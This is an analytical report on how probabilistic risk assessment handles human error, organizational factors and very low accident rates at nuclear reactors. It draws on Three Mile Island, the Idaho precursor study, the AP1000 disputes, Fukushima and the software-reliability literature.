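Defenders of PRA had a good answer to the charge that their method had missed Three Mile Island. The Reactor Safety Study had ranked small leaks above large pipe ruptures as contributors to risk, and it had also listed human error and ordinary disturbances, such as a loss of feedwater, as important contributors. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that neither the NRC's researchers nor its regulators had given these findings enough weight in setting their priorities.

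Robert Bernero, an NRC official, made the same point in 1983, in a remark reprinted in Lochbaum's *Failing the Grade* (2000). He said the nuclear community had become so absorbed in using PRA to set safety goals that it neglected the practical uses, which "had anticipated a TMI-type event". *Three Mile Island*, a report by GAO, the investigative office of Congress, reviewed the inquiries into the accident and reported that the NRC had known about many of the deficiencies for some time but had considered most of them unimportant, given how it licensed reactors.

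So the study had identified the right class of accident, and a regulator who took it seriously would have worried more about stuck relief valves. It predicted the crew's errors less well. The human errors in its trees were mostly omissions, such as failing to reopen a valve, but the core melted because the crew misread the plant and cut back the flow from working emergency pumps.

### The Idaho study

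In 1979 the NRC set up a program to learn from accidents that nearly happened. According to NRC (1999), this was a response to the Lewis review. The program's analysts calculate how close real incidents, called precursors, came to damaging the core, partly to check the accidents that PRAs predict. In the late 1990s, researchers at a government laboratory in Idaho used these incidents to study how much people had contributed to them.

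Their preliminary report, in February 2000, covered 20 incidents. Lochbaum, the nuclear safety engineer at the UCS, quoted its figures for human performance, which accounted for 5 to 8% of the risk in existing PRAs but an average of over 90% of "event importance" in the 20 incidents. The two percentages measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't by itself show that PRAs were missing most of the human contribution.

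The first figure is a share of predicted accidents. It includes only human actions that have their own entry in the trees. Most of these actions are steps operators should take in an emergency. If a pump fails because a mechanic assembled it badly, the PRA normally counts that as a pump failure.

The second percentage concerns incidents that happened. The Idaho researchers calculated the chance of core damage given everything that had gone wrong, then subtracted the plant's ordinary chance of core damage over the same period to get the event importance. To find how much of it came from equipment that had failed because of people, they asked five questions about each failed component, such as whether poor maintenance had made the failure more likely, or whether managers had ignored a notice from the industry. If any answer was yes, they counted that component's failure as entirely human.

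Suppose a mechanic at the plant with two backup generators, which would damage its core 9 times in a million years, reassembles one generator wrongly and nobody notices for a year. The plant then has only one working generator if outside power fails, so the frequency of core damage rises to 0.1 × 0.03 × 0.1, or 300 in a million. The event importance is the increase, 291 in a million, and the Idaho method attributes 100% of it to human error. The plant's PRA could put the human share of generator failures at zero, and both figures would be correct, because the PRA's 3% failure rate already includes mistakes like the mechanic's.

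The way the researchers selected incidents also raised the second percentage. The final version, the NRC's 2002 *Review of Findings for Human Performance Contribution to Risk in Operating Events*, began with 48 incidents. The researchers dropped 11 in which people had played no direct part and calculated the human share for 23 of the rest, which averages 92%. The report's text gives the average as 62% without explaining the difference, but counting the 11 dropped incidents as zero produces that figure. The lower figure is probably better, though the researchers warned that they had also favoured well-documented incidents in which the human role was likely to stand out.

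The 5 to 8% figure is no more certain. Jack Rosenthal, who ran the NRC's human factors branch, told a March 2000 hearing of the agency's outside expert advisers that PRAs put the human share at 10 to 50%, depending on the plant and on what the analyst chose to count as human performance (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, *Human Factors Subcommittee*, 2000). In one class of reactors, a single action, switching the emergency pumps to a new source of water when their tank runs low, accounted for 6% of core damage on average.

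#### Errors that wait

The study's most useful result is that four-fifths of the 270 human errors the researchers found in 37 incidents were latent, meaning that someone had made them before the incident began and they had gone unnoticed. Design errors played a part in 81% of the incidents, maintenance errors in 76% and operating errors in 54%. In 41% of the incidents, the utility had failed to act on a known problem or a warning.

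The incident with the highest importance occurred at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas in January 1996, when ice crystals clogged the screens on the plant's cooling water intake. Engineers had undersized the pipes meant to warm the water and had decided that this kind of ice could not form there. Plant staff had disregarded a notice from the Army Corps of Engineers that such ice could form. Operators then separated two water systems without using a written procedure. None of these errors would have been serious alone, but together they raised the chance of core damage to about one in 190.

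Production pressure caused an earlier incident at Wolf Creek, in 1994. According to Rosenthal, managers had decided on the quickest refuelling in the plant's history, so crews did several maintenance jobs at once while the reactor was still hot. Workers opened valves that drained water from the cooling system, but the operators recovered in time.

Analysts' standard reply to findings like these was that the generators' failure rate already includes failures caused by poor maintenance, so there is no need to model the managers. Rosenthal said colleagues asked him why it should matter that people cause all the failures of diesel generators if the NRC wants the generators to work 95% of the time and they work 96% of the time.

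George Apostolakis, who chaired the subcommittee, thought the reply would be right if a plant had only one piece of equipment. But the same hurried maintenance department services both generators, the pumps and the valves, so each component's failure rate can be accurate without showing that the components are likely to fail together. Organizational failure is a common cause, like a fire, but it doesn't appear on a drawing of the plant.

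### The gauge that was not there

PRAs can also go wrong by expecting too much of workers. Lochbaum's example is the pool of water that cools used fuel at the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania. He and another engineer, Donald Prevatte, had raised concerns about its safety, and the NRC commissioned a risk analysis. The analysts assumed that workers would start restoring cooling as soon as the pool reached 125 degrees Fahrenheit.

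When the two engineers challenged this assumption, the NRC replied that the plant's licence required the pool to stay below 125 degrees and that the workers were trained to follow the licence. The engineers pointed out that the workers had no instrument for reading the pool's temperature, but the NRC kept the assumption. Lochbaum estimated that it lowered the calculated probability by a factor of at least 10 and perhaps 100.

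Lochbaum was a party to this dispute, and the factor is his own, but the mistake is easy to understand. An analyst who has no data on how a crew behaves is likely to assume it follows the rules. Finding the error required only a visit to the control room or a conversation with someone who worked there, not a theory of organizations.

### Tables of error rates

Analysts estimate human error using methods called "human reliability analysis". The oldest method still in wide use is the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Alan Swain and Henry Guttmann of Sandia National Laboratories published as a handbook in 1983. Swain had worked on human error for the Reactor Safety Study. An analyst using THERP breaks a task into steps, looks up an error rate for each step in a table, and adjusts it for conditions such as stress. The analyst then allows for the chance that someone will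 notice the error and for the tendency of one error to lead to another.

The last adjustment can make an enormous difference. The handbook gives a 0.003 chance that a worker will skip an item on a long checklist. Suppose the worker has to reopen two valves after a test, as at Three Mile Island. If the two omissions are independent, the chance of both is 0.003 × 0.003, or 9 in a million. But someone who forgets one valve will probably forget the other. For what the handbook calls high dependence, the chance of the second error after the first is:

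(1 + 0.003) ÷ 2, or about 0.5

The chance of leaving both valves closed is then 0.0015, 167 times higher. The analyst chooses among five levels of dependence, largely by judgment.

THERP is well suited to slips. It handles mistaken decisions mainly through a curve showing how the chance that a crew has failed to diagnose a problem falls with time. The standard curve gives one in 10 after ten minutes, one in 1,000 after half an hour and one in 10,000 after an hour. At Three Mile Island, the operators had still not recognized the open valve after two hours. One case cannot refute a probability, but this one shows that the curve leaves out the crew's confidence. Extra time helps a crew much less when it is confident and wrong than when it knows it is confused.

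The error rates rest heavily on Swain and Guttmann's judgment, because there were few records from reactors. Better records would not necessarily have made the rates reliable. Barry Quigley, a senior reactor operator, said in a written statement to the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that only 1% of errors in an NRC database were attributed to fatigue, compared with about 30% of consequential errors in transport accident data. He thought investigators at nuclear plants tended to stop once they had written "personnel error".

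### Methods for mistaken decisions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission started a project at Brookhaven in 1992 to find a way to represent errors of commission and the links between one error and the next. Further work led to A Technique for Human Event Analysis (ATHEANA). Its developers started from the idea that when trained crews do something dangerous, it is usually because the situation makes the action look right. They called such a situation an error-forcing context.

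The analyst first describes an accident as the crew would expect it to unfold, based on training and procedures. The analyst then looks for variations in which the same training would mislead them, for example because an instrument has failed or because two faults together look like a different, familiar fault. For each variation, the analyst multiplies the probability of the context, the probability that the crew takes the unsafe action in that context, and the probability that nobody corrects it in time.

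Suppose that in one accident in 100, a relief valve sticks open while its light shows it is closed. If half of all crews would then cut the emergency cooling, and a fifth of those would fail to restore it in time, the probability of this sequence in any given accident is 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one in 1,000. An analyst who asked only how often a well-informed crew would cut the emergency cooling might have estimated a far lower probability.

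This method answers the complaint that PRA ignores mistaken decisions, because it requires analysts to look for reasons why a sensible person would do the wrong thing. However, it is laborious, and its numbers come from expert judgment. Apostolakis recalled one of the developers saying that they would not produce tables of error rates, since everything depended on the particular plant and event. Apostolakis wondered what data anyone could then give the analysts. As with the rest of a PRA, analysts also cannot be certain that their search is complete.

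Other methods multiplied. A review for the British safety regulator, HSE, identified 72 potential tools and ruled out 37 of them without further investigation.

### Testing the methods on real crews

With so many methods in use, the International HRA Empirical Study, in which the NRC took part, tested whether any of them predicted what crews would do. Fourteen crews of licensed operators worked through simulated accidents in a full control-room simulator at the Halden research reactor project in Norway. Before seeing the results, 13 teams of analysts used different methods to predict how likely the crews were to fail at particular tasks, and why.

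In one simulated accident, a tube broke inside a steam generator and crews had to isolate the generator within a set time. When the symptoms were clear, one of the 14 crews was too slow. When a second fault hid the usual radiation alarm, seven of the 14 were too slow. A later stage of the harder accident closely resembled Three Mile Island, with a relief valve leaking while its indicator showed that it was closed. All seven crews that faced this situation failed to shut the backup valve within the five minutes allowed.

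The analysts were fairly good at predicting which tasks would be hard, but their probabilities for the same task often differed by a factor of ten or more. Many were too optimistic about the hardest tasks. In a second study, at an American plant's training simulator, two or three teams applied each of four methods. Analysts using the same method on the same task disagreed substantially, which means that much of the variation came from the analysts rather than the methods.

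The simulator studies could test predictions of frequent failure, but not of rare failure. If all 14 crews succeed at a task, the true failure rate could still be as high as 19% at the usual 95% confidence level. PRAs often use error rates of one in 1,000 or less, and checking such a rate would take thousands of runs. Crews in a simulator also know that something is about to go wrong.

The NRC used the lessons to develop its current general method, the Integrated Human Event Analysis System, and in 2022 published a version for assessing incidents. The analyst considers five things people must do: notice information, understand it, decide, act, and coordinate with other teams. A task can fail because someone gets one of these wrong or because the crew runs out of time. If the probability of such an error is 1% and the probability of running out of time is 5%, the combined probability is 0.01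 + 0.05 − (0.01 × 0.05), or just under 6%. The base rates draw on research into human error in many fields, and the analyst must record which conditions justify each adjustment. That should make it easier to trace why analysts disagree, but it may not reduce their disagreements.

Coordination between teams was a late addition to this kind of analysis. The Idaho researchers Joe and Boring (2014) still called aspects of team performance "underspecified" in *Modeling and Quantification of Team Performance in Human Reliability Analysis*. A 1992 loss of outside power at the Oconee plant in South Carolina had already shown why they matter. Staff at the nearby hydroelectric station that supplied the plant's emergency power took actions affecting that supply without telling the reactor's control room.

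### Putting management into the model

None of these methods explains why a plant has tired operators or careless maintenance. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, an engineer at Stanford University, developed a way to extend a PRA to include management. She starts with the equipment failures in the PRA, identifies the decisions and actions that make each failure more or less likely, and then examines how management affects those decisions and actions.

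Suppose a plant has two generators, and each fails 1% of the time when it is maintained well and 10% of the time when it is maintained badly. The same crew maintains both, so either both are maintained well or both are maintained badly. The chance of bad maintenance is 10% on a normal schedule and 40% when the crew is under pressure to restart the plant quickly.

| | Normal schedule | Rushed schedule |
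|---|---|---|
| Chance that one generator fails | 1.9% | 4.6% |
| Chance that both fail | 0.11% | 0.41% |
| Core damage per million years | 11 | 41 |

Rushing the work makes each generator about 2.4 times as likely to fail, but core damage nearly four times as likely. This illustrates Apostolakis's objection to relying on failure rates, because an analyst who used the 4.6% failure rate and treated the generators as independent would get 21 core damage accidents per million years instead of 41.

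Around 1990, Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck applied this kind of analysis to the heat-resistant tiles on the space shuttle. They found that about 15% of the tiles accounted for about 85% of the risk from tile failure, and traced part of the problem to management, including time pressure and low pay for the technicians who installed the tiles. NASA could use these findings to give the critical tiles more attention, even if the estimate of total risk was wrong.

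Apostolakis and his colleagues took a different approach in the 1990s with the Work Process Analysis Model. They divided a job such as maintenance into stages, from deciding which repairs come first to testing the equipment afterwards, and rated the organization on the qualities that matter at each stage. They then used the ratings to adjust the probability that several components would fail together. At the hearing in 2000, Apostolakis criticized studies that merely listed "knowledge" as a cause of error. A manager who ranks repairs needs to understand the whole plant, while a mechanic needs to understand a valve, so no one can fix the problem unless the analyst says whose knowledge was lacking.

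Both approaches are weakest where they link management to probability. No one has good data on how much a rushed schedule raises the chance of bad maintenance, so experts have to estimate the 10% and the 40%. Managers also change faster than failure records accumulate. The approaches faced an institutional obstacle too. Mario Bonaca, a member of the advisory committee, said at the hearing that the NRC's commissioners had never denied that organizational issues were important for safety, but regarded them as the industry's business.

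### People who rescue plants

Counting only errors is one-sided, because people also stop accidents. The Idaho researchers left these successes out of their percentages but acknowledged that operators had ended all the incidents safely. Lewis and colleagues had cited the Browns Ferry crew when they criticized the Reactor Safety Study for giving operators too little credit.

At Fort Calhoun in Nebraska in 1992, a safety valve stuck open while the reactor was running, much as at Three Mile Island. The crew coped well, using procedures and instruments that the industry had introduced after 1979. Rosenthal called it the best test of those reforms he could think of, though he knew of very few similar cases. At Oconee in 1997, two emergency pumps ran without enough water and were damaged because the level gauges on a tank were faulty. The operators saved the third pump by keeping it from starting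 automatically. The plant had been testing the pumps every quarter, as the rules required, but the fault was in the gauges.

Analysts can include rescues that follow a procedure. Improvised rescues are much harder to assign a probability, because they depend on someone doing something that nobody planned. If analysts leave out both unforeseen mistakes and unforeseen rescues, the errors partly cancel, but there is no reason to expect them to be the same size.

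#### The reply from high-reliability organizations

A group at the University of California, Berkeley, including Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, challenged Perrow's pessimism more directly. In the 1980s they studied what they called high-reliability organizations, which did dangerous, complicated work with remarkably few accidents. These included aircraft carriers, air traffic control and a nuclear plant.

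Perrow had argued that no organization could be both centralized and decentralized, but the Berkeley group found that aircraft carriers switched between the two. In routine work sailors followed a strict hierarchy, but in busy periods authority passed to whoever had the relevant expertise, and even a junior sailor could halt a landing that looked unsafe. The crews also trained constantly, checked one another's work and rewarded people for reporting their own mistakes.

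The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of US nuclear weapons. He expected this history to favour the Berkeley group, since the military had money, discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accident, but he found a long series of near misses. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard at a base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring caused the alarm to trigger the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off, and an officer had to drive onto the runway to stop them. An unplanned interaction between two safety devices had created the danger, as Perrow would have predicted.

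Sagan's cases can also support the other side, because none of the near misses ended in an accidental nuclear explosion. La Porte replied that his group had never said such organizations were free of accidents, only that some of them did far better than Perrow's theory suggests. But the group had chosen organizations with good records, so its work cannot show how many others followed the same practices and failed.

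The comparison between reactors and aircraft carriers has another weakness. A carrier's crew handles thousands of landings a year and quickly learns from its mistakes, but a reactor's crew may go a whole career without a serious accident and has to learn mainly from simulators and warnings from other plants.

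## Can such small probabilities be known at all?

Some sociologists argue that nobody could ever gather enough evidence to show that a reactor's accident rate is as low as one in a million per year. Analysts accused of leaving something out could reply that the next model would include it, but no better model could meet this objection.

### How long a test would take

If accidents happen at random at a constant rate *r* per reactor-year, the chance of running for *T* reactor-years without one is e^(−*rT*). That chance falls to 5% when *T* is about 3 ÷ *r*, so an accident-free record of that length gives 95% confidence that the true rate is below *r*. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would therefore take about 3 million reactor-years without an accident. The world has a little over 400 power reactors, which would need roughly 7,000 years to build up that record.

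If one accident occurred during that time, the requirement would rise to about 4.7 million reactor-years. The calculation also understates the difficulty, because it treats all reactors as alike. Designs change every few decades, and a regulator has to decide about a new one before it has run.

The Reactor Safety Study's estimate of 5 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years was easier to check, but doing so would still take 60,000 reactor-years, or about 140 years for today's fleet. Manufacturers have claimed lower and lower rates, which would take even longer to check against operating experience.

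### The same limit in software

Engineers who write software for aircraft have the same problem. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight-control program that should have a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a program would fail about once in 10 billion hours, so testers with one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years.

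Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, also asked whether testers could save time by extrapolating from how a program improves as programmers fix its bugs. In one experiment, a program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If the trend continued, the programmers would have to fix 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. The bugs that cause frequent failures turn up first, so each improvement takes longer than the one before.

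They found an exception for programs that act rarely. If a program receives one input a month and testers can try one every tenth of a second, the test takes 16 days. A reactor's emergency shutdown system is closer to this case than a flight-control program is, but testers would need to know what real emergencies look like.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar result with Bayes' theorem. Suppose an observer starts out knowing almost nothing about a program's failure rate, and it then runs for *t*₀ hours without failing. The chance that it will run for another *t* hours is:

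*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

A program that has run for 1,000 hours without a failure has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours, but only about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another million. An engineer who gives it an even chance of lasting a million hours after so short a test must essentially have believed that before the test began.

A development method's good record does not help much either. If a method has succeeded all ten times a company has used it, the same kind of reasoning gives it an 11 in 12 chance of succeeding again. The remaining 8% chance of failure is far too high to support a claim of one in a billion.

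Littlewood and Strigini allowed that extremely reliable products might exist. They noted that American telephone switches had reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year, at least until a large outage in January 1990. But they argued that engineers who build such a product cannot know they have succeeded until people have used it a great deal.

### Downer and Ramana's argument

The sociologist John Downer and the physicist M. V. Ramana built a broader argument on this limit in *Empires built on sand* (2020), which begins with the reasons people trust engineers. Sociologists of science have long held that every test and model involves judgment, but most concede that this rarely matters in engineering, because somebody soon finds out if engineers misjudge a bridge or a phone.

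Engineers cannot quickly observe a reactor's accident rate, so they have to infer it from tests of parts and from models that must cover decades of corrosion, weather, earthquakes and human behaviour. Because the claimed rate is so low, even a slight chance that a model is wrong can matter more than any risk the model includes.

Some illustrative figures show how much. Suppose a PRA gives a rate of one in a million, and the analysts are 99% sure that the model is sound. If it is unsound, they think the rate is one in 1,000. Their overall estimate should be:

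(0.99 × 0.000001) + (0.01 × 0.001) = about 11 in a million

More than 90% of that total comes from the 1% doubt. If the plant added another pump and halved the rate in the model, the total would hardly change. Analysts who treat probabilities as degrees of belief can accept this and publish the higher figure. But they would have guessed both the 1% and the one in 1,000, and the figure depends almost entirely on those guesses.

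Downer and Ramana also argued that we should expect reactors to be unreliable for the same reason that their reliability is unknowable, because engineers who lack the knowledge to predict failures also lack the knowledge to prevent them. This does not follow, because designers who do not know how strong an earthquake will be can still make the walls thicker, and the building may then be far stronger than anyone can prove. The engineers' ignorance is a reason to suspect that a reactor is less safe than its makers claim, but it does not show that the reactor is less safe.

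They also cited the Lewis review as having reached very similar conclusions, although its members had considered the method sound.

The argument is most persuasive as a criticism of how officials use the estimates. After Fukushima, Vermont tried to close an ageing reactor on safety grounds, and a federal appeals court ruled in 2013 that only the NRC could judge reactor safety. In 2004 the NRC advised its staff not to tell the public "I cannot guarantee" or "there are no guarantees in life", because such statements cause outrage. Even if the NRC's estimates are correct, people can object to officials who present them as more certain than they are.

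### Two disputes over the AP1000

Downer and Ramana's main example is the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor design that the NRC first certified in 2005. Westinghouse estimated 4.2 core melts per 10 million reactor-years. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is that low would take about 7 million accident-free reactor-years, or 17,000 years for a fleet as large as today's.

Westinghouse based its case for safety largely on a new emergency cooling system. A steel containment vessel surrounds the reactor, and a concrete shield building with a large water tank in its roof surrounds the vessel. If normal cooling fails, valves open and water pours over the hot steel. As the water evaporates, air flows in through openings in the side of the building, rises past the vessel and leaves at the top. The system can work for up to 72 hours without pumps or outside power.

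#### Corrosion

Arnold Gundersen, a former nuclear industry executive turned whistleblower, argued that the openings let in moist air, which could corrode the steel vessel, and gave radioactive material a way out if the vessel leaked. In an ordinary plant, the outer building would help contain the leak.

Westinghouse replied that the steel was unusually thick and that regular inspections would find any corrosion long before it became a problem. The NRC agreed that the maintenance programme was acceptable. Gundersen answered that inspectors had missed serious corrosion before. At the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, corrosion had gone through the containment's metal before anyone found it in 2009. He also thought the AP1000 would be harder to inspect than most plants.

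#### The shield building

The other dispute began inside the NRC. John Ma, a structural engineer who had worked there since the agency was formed, objected in writing to the design of the shield building. About 60% of its wall consisted of prefabricated modules with fewer steel ties than the rest. When tested with a force pushing through the face of the wall, these modules proved more brittle than the American Concrete Institute's code allowed. Westinghouse could not complete another test, for forces acting along the wall, because its facilities were too limited.

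The NRC gave Ma a detailed reply, which Downer and Ramana set out with his answers:

| The NRC's position | Ma's answer |
|---|---|
| The code's authors did not have this new kind of module in mind, so failing the test did not prove it unsafe. | A new design calls for more caution, not less. |
| Earthquakes mainly push along the wall. Only objects thrown by tornadoes push through it, and with less force. | The building is a cylinder, so an earthquake pushes both ways at once. |
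| Computer models with cautious assumptions could replace the missing test. | The software suited regular structures, and nobody can tell what is cautious without understanding the building. |
| The code was not compulsory. | The NRC was accepting a lower standard for a building that mattered more than usual. |

The NRC conceded that changes to satisfy Ma would make the building more robust, but said it had no power to require them. It also said it could not reject the computer analysis without specific information that the results were wrong.

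Downer and Ramana concluded that the NRC had settled both disputes by procedure because evidence and logic alone could not have resolved them. This is partly true, since no experiment in 2010 could have shown how diligently inspectors would work decades later. But a larger laboratory could have carried out the missing test on the modules, and engineers can calculate which way an earthquake pushes a cylinder. Much of Ma's case therefore concerns evidence that the NRC could have asked for and obtained.

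### Rules on paper and in practice

In its reply to Gundersen, Westinghouse assumed that staff would carry out the maintenance programme as written. The British sociologist Brian Wynne argued that complicated technologies never run quite like that, because staff have to interpret the designers' rules in situations the designers could not always foresee.

*Disowning Fukushima* (Downer, 2013) draws on Wynne's account of Three Mile Island. Wynne thought the operators had responded rationally to ambiguous rules and information. In his view, anyone who says that more competent operators would have prevented the accident assumes that somebody could have complete knowledge of the reactor. *In the shadow of Tomioka* (Downer, 2014) quotes a passage in which Wynne wrote that the point at which adapted rules become unsafe "is never clearly definable", though people are under pressure to define it after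 an accident.

This is a deeper problem for analysts than an underestimated error rate. They can count how often workers leave a valve closed, because everyone agrees it should be open, but they cannot count dangerous shortcuts if nobody can say in advance which ones are dangerous. However, equipment failure rates already include the effects of bad shortcuts, so Wynne's point matters most for rare combinations of events, which have no failure records.

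### The defences after Fukushima

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power supply at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Before then, people had often put the chance of a severe accident at one in 100,000 per reactor-year.

An accident ought to reduce confidence in a very low estimate of the accident rate. Suppose someone is 90% sure that the rate is one accident per 100,000 reactor-years and thinks that otherwise it is one per 1,000. If a fleet then has one accident in 1,000 reactor-years, that person should be only about 20% sure of the lower rate. Downer described four defences that let experts treat an accident as no evidence against their method.

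| Defence | Argument after Fukushima | Downer's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretive | The plant did not really fail, because the tsunami was larger than its designers had to plan for. | Deciding how large a tsunami to plan for is part of the assessment. |
| Relevance | An old Japanese plant is a poor guide to other plants. | The reactors were an American design that other countries had also approved. |
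| Compliance | The calculations were sound, but people broke the rules. | People always break some rules, so analysts have to allow for it. |
| Redemption | Experts have found the mistake and corrected it. | They cannot show that they have found all the others. |

The American Nuclear Society used the interpretive defence when it suggested that people could consider Fukushima a "success", given the scale of a disaster that the designers had not considered. This is a fair defence of the engineers who built the plant to the specification they had, but not of a risk analyst who claims to have estimated the chance of a meltdown from all causes. Geologists knew that a similar tsunami had hit the area in 869, and Downer reports that their data suggested one about every thousand years. If a wave that size was enough to melt the core, the accident rate at that site was at least about one in 1,000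 a year, a hundred times the popular figure.

The relevance defence is sometimes right, since a tsunami cannot reach a plant far from the sea. But it has a poor record. Three years before Chernobyl, the head of safety at the International Atomic Energy Agency wrote that a meltdown like the one at Three Mile Island was "practically impossible" in reactors of the Chernobyl type. An accident can also discredit a method used at plants that do not face the same hazard. If analysts at an inland plant estimate river floods the way others estimated tsunamis, they have reason to doubt their results.

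*Why Fukushima Was Preventable*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gave a version of the compliance defence. Downer replied that almost any particular crime was preventable, but nobody concludes from this that crime can be eliminated.

The redemption defence is the hardest of the four to dismiss, because engineers learn by correcting mistakes. Downer accepted that the lessons of Fukushima would improve risk assessments, but said nobody could know by how much. He also asked how many more accidents it would take before analysts could be confident in their estimates.

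He granted that all four defences had some truth. One way to tell a fair defence from an excuse is to ask whether the analysts stated the exception beforehand. If they had said "one in 100,000, provided no wave comes over the sea wall", the tsunami would not have contradicted them. But a regulator would then have asked how often waves come over the sea wall.

### Why airliners are different

Downer's general argument seems to prove too much, because modern airliners are extremely reliable despite being too complex to test completely. Downer (2024) addresses this puzzle in *Rational Accidents*, arguing that even the most rigorous assessment can miss errors, so engineers should not be able to achieve near-perfect reliability through tests and models alone.

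Downer argues that airliners became reliable because the aviation industry learned from its crashes, an explanation he had sketched in the 2013 paper. Over billions of flights, thousands of accidents showed engineers what their models had missed. Manufacturers also changed their designs slowly, so the lessons from one aircraft still applied to the next. The nuclear industry has far fewer reactors, of more varied designs, and no public would tolerate thousands of reactor accidents while engineers learned. Downer concludes that the success of airliners should make people doubt claims that other technologies are as reliable.

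This is a better argument than the claim that engineers cannot build what they cannot predict, because it explains how one industry succeeded. It also implies that reactor builders should change their designs as little as possible. Westinghouse did the opposite with the AP1000, replacing cooling systems that engineers had used for decades with one that does not depend on generators, which floodwater disabled at Fukushima. The new design removed a known way to fail but may have added unknown ones, and a regulator cannot use a rule against novelty to judge whether the change was worthwhile.

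### What analysts can learn from testing the parts

Analysts do not need the millions of reactor-years that critics demand, because they do not have to test the whole reactor. In this report's opening example, a plant with two backup generators damaged its core 9 times in a million years. Confirming that directly would take about 330,000 accident-free reactor-years, but plants can check the inputs to that figure far sooner.

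They can even check the chance that both generators fail together, which was 0.0009 in the example. About 3,300 joint tests without a double failure would be enough, and 400 plants each running one a month would finish in nine months. So Downer and Ramana go too far when they describe reactor estimates as cut off from "any empirical feedback".

However, the tests have to resemble a real emergency. Generators can start in every monthly test and still fail when a wave floods the building. Littlewood and Strigini also pointed out that engineers often base their model of how the parts fit together on the design itself, so the model may repeat a mistake in the design. Software teams have separately written versions of the same program so that one might work when another failed. This helped less than they had hoped, partly because an input that is hard for one team tends to be hard for the others.

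Analysts can also reply that someone has to decide whether to build the reactor, and that the decision needs some estimate of the accident rate, even a poor one. The rate may not have to be very low to justify building. If an accident would cost $500 billion and a reactor is worth $50 million a year more than the alternative, the reactor is worth building on cost alone if the accident rate is below one in 10,000 a year. Showing that would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, which today's fleet would accumulate in about 70 years rather than 7,000.

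In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their earlier paper and defended the use of probability. They complained that readers thought the paper had set a fixed limit on what engineers can show, when the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the accuracy of the simulation had then become a greater concern. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for the planned British version of the EPR, a French reactor, could fail at most once in a billion demands, whereas the one at the Sizewell B plant 20 years earlier had been allowed one failure in 10 million.

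Littlewood and Strigini thought an analyst should state both how low the failure rate is and how confident people should be in that claim. If the analysis shows little ground for confidence, they considered that "a benefit, not a defect" of using probabilities. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) also wanted analysts to treat confidence formally, and expected expert judgment to remain part of it.

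### Would the objection rule out all assurances of safety?

If nobody can show that a reactor melts down less than once in a million years, then describing its thick walls, trained staff and several layers of backup doesn't show it either. An official who calls a reactor "safe enough" without giving a number is still claiming that accidents will be very rare, and has no better evidence for it. Gundersen's complaint was about inspections and Ma's was about a building code, so their disputes cast as much doubt on traditional engineering assurances as on PRA.

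The authorities that certify airliner software had already concluded in their guidelines that no available method could estimate the chance of a software error with enough confidence, so they asked developers to follow good practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini objected that nobody had shown that good practice made failures rare enough. To their dismay, some people later cited their paper in defence of the guidelines. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, warned that engineers who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk where they could have measured reliability.

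Downer and Ramana could accept all this, since they object to official confidence in reactor safety however officials express it. But the argument doesn't support critics who would replace PRA with engineering rules. It also leaves the critics unable to say how dangerous reactors are, unless they can use the accident record.

More modest reliability claims can be tested. Under draft British guidance from 1991, the nuclear industry could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, a rate that testers could check with about 30,000 trials. A plant that needs more protection than that must have a separate safeguard. Two such safeguards would fail together only once in 100 million demands if they were independent, so designers still have to defend the assumption of independence.

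Regulators can also take precautions that are useful even if the estimates are wrong, such as keeping reactors away from cities and planning for large evacuations. Downer and Ramana argue that faith in low probabilities has discouraged both, citing Indian Point, a plant 35 miles north of Manhattan. But regulators still need some idea of how likely an accident is when they decide how far from cities reactors should be and how much to spend on evacuation plans.

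## Has the accident record borne out the critics?

The world's power reactors had run for an estimated 20,600 reactor-years by the end of 2025. *Estimating the Frequency of Nuclear Accidents* (Raju 2016) gives a total of 15,247 reactor-years through 2012, based on International Atomic Energy Agency data. GRS, a German reactor-safety organization, counts 415 reactors in operation, and a fleet of that size would have added about 5,400 reactor-years from 2013 through 2025. This record is far too short to confirm an accident rate of one per million reactor-years, but a few accidents are enough to cast doubt on such a rate.

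### Counting core melts

If core melts happen independently and at a constant rate, we can calculate how many to expect. Multiplying the rate by the number of reactor-years gives the expected number, *m*. The chance of exactly *n* core melts is then:

*m*ⁿ × e^(−*m*) ÷ *n*!

The Reactor Safety Study estimated 5 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years, so 20,000 reactor-years should produce one on average. Under a Poisson distribution, there is a 37% chance of no melts in that time, 37% of one, 18% of two and 8% of three or more. Every list of core melts includes Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

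Raju, a physicist, adds three less famous accidents at commercial reactors, bringing the count to six. Fuel melted at Saint-Laurent in France in 1969 and 1980, and at Greifswald in East Germany in 1989. The table shows how likely each count would be at different accident rates.

| Core melts per reactor-year | Expected in 20,000 reactor-years | Chance of three or more | Chance of six or more |
|---|---|---|---|
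| 3 in 10,000 (the study's upper bound) | 6 | 94% | 55% |
| 5 in 100,000 (the study's estimate) | 1 | 8% | 1 in 1,700 |
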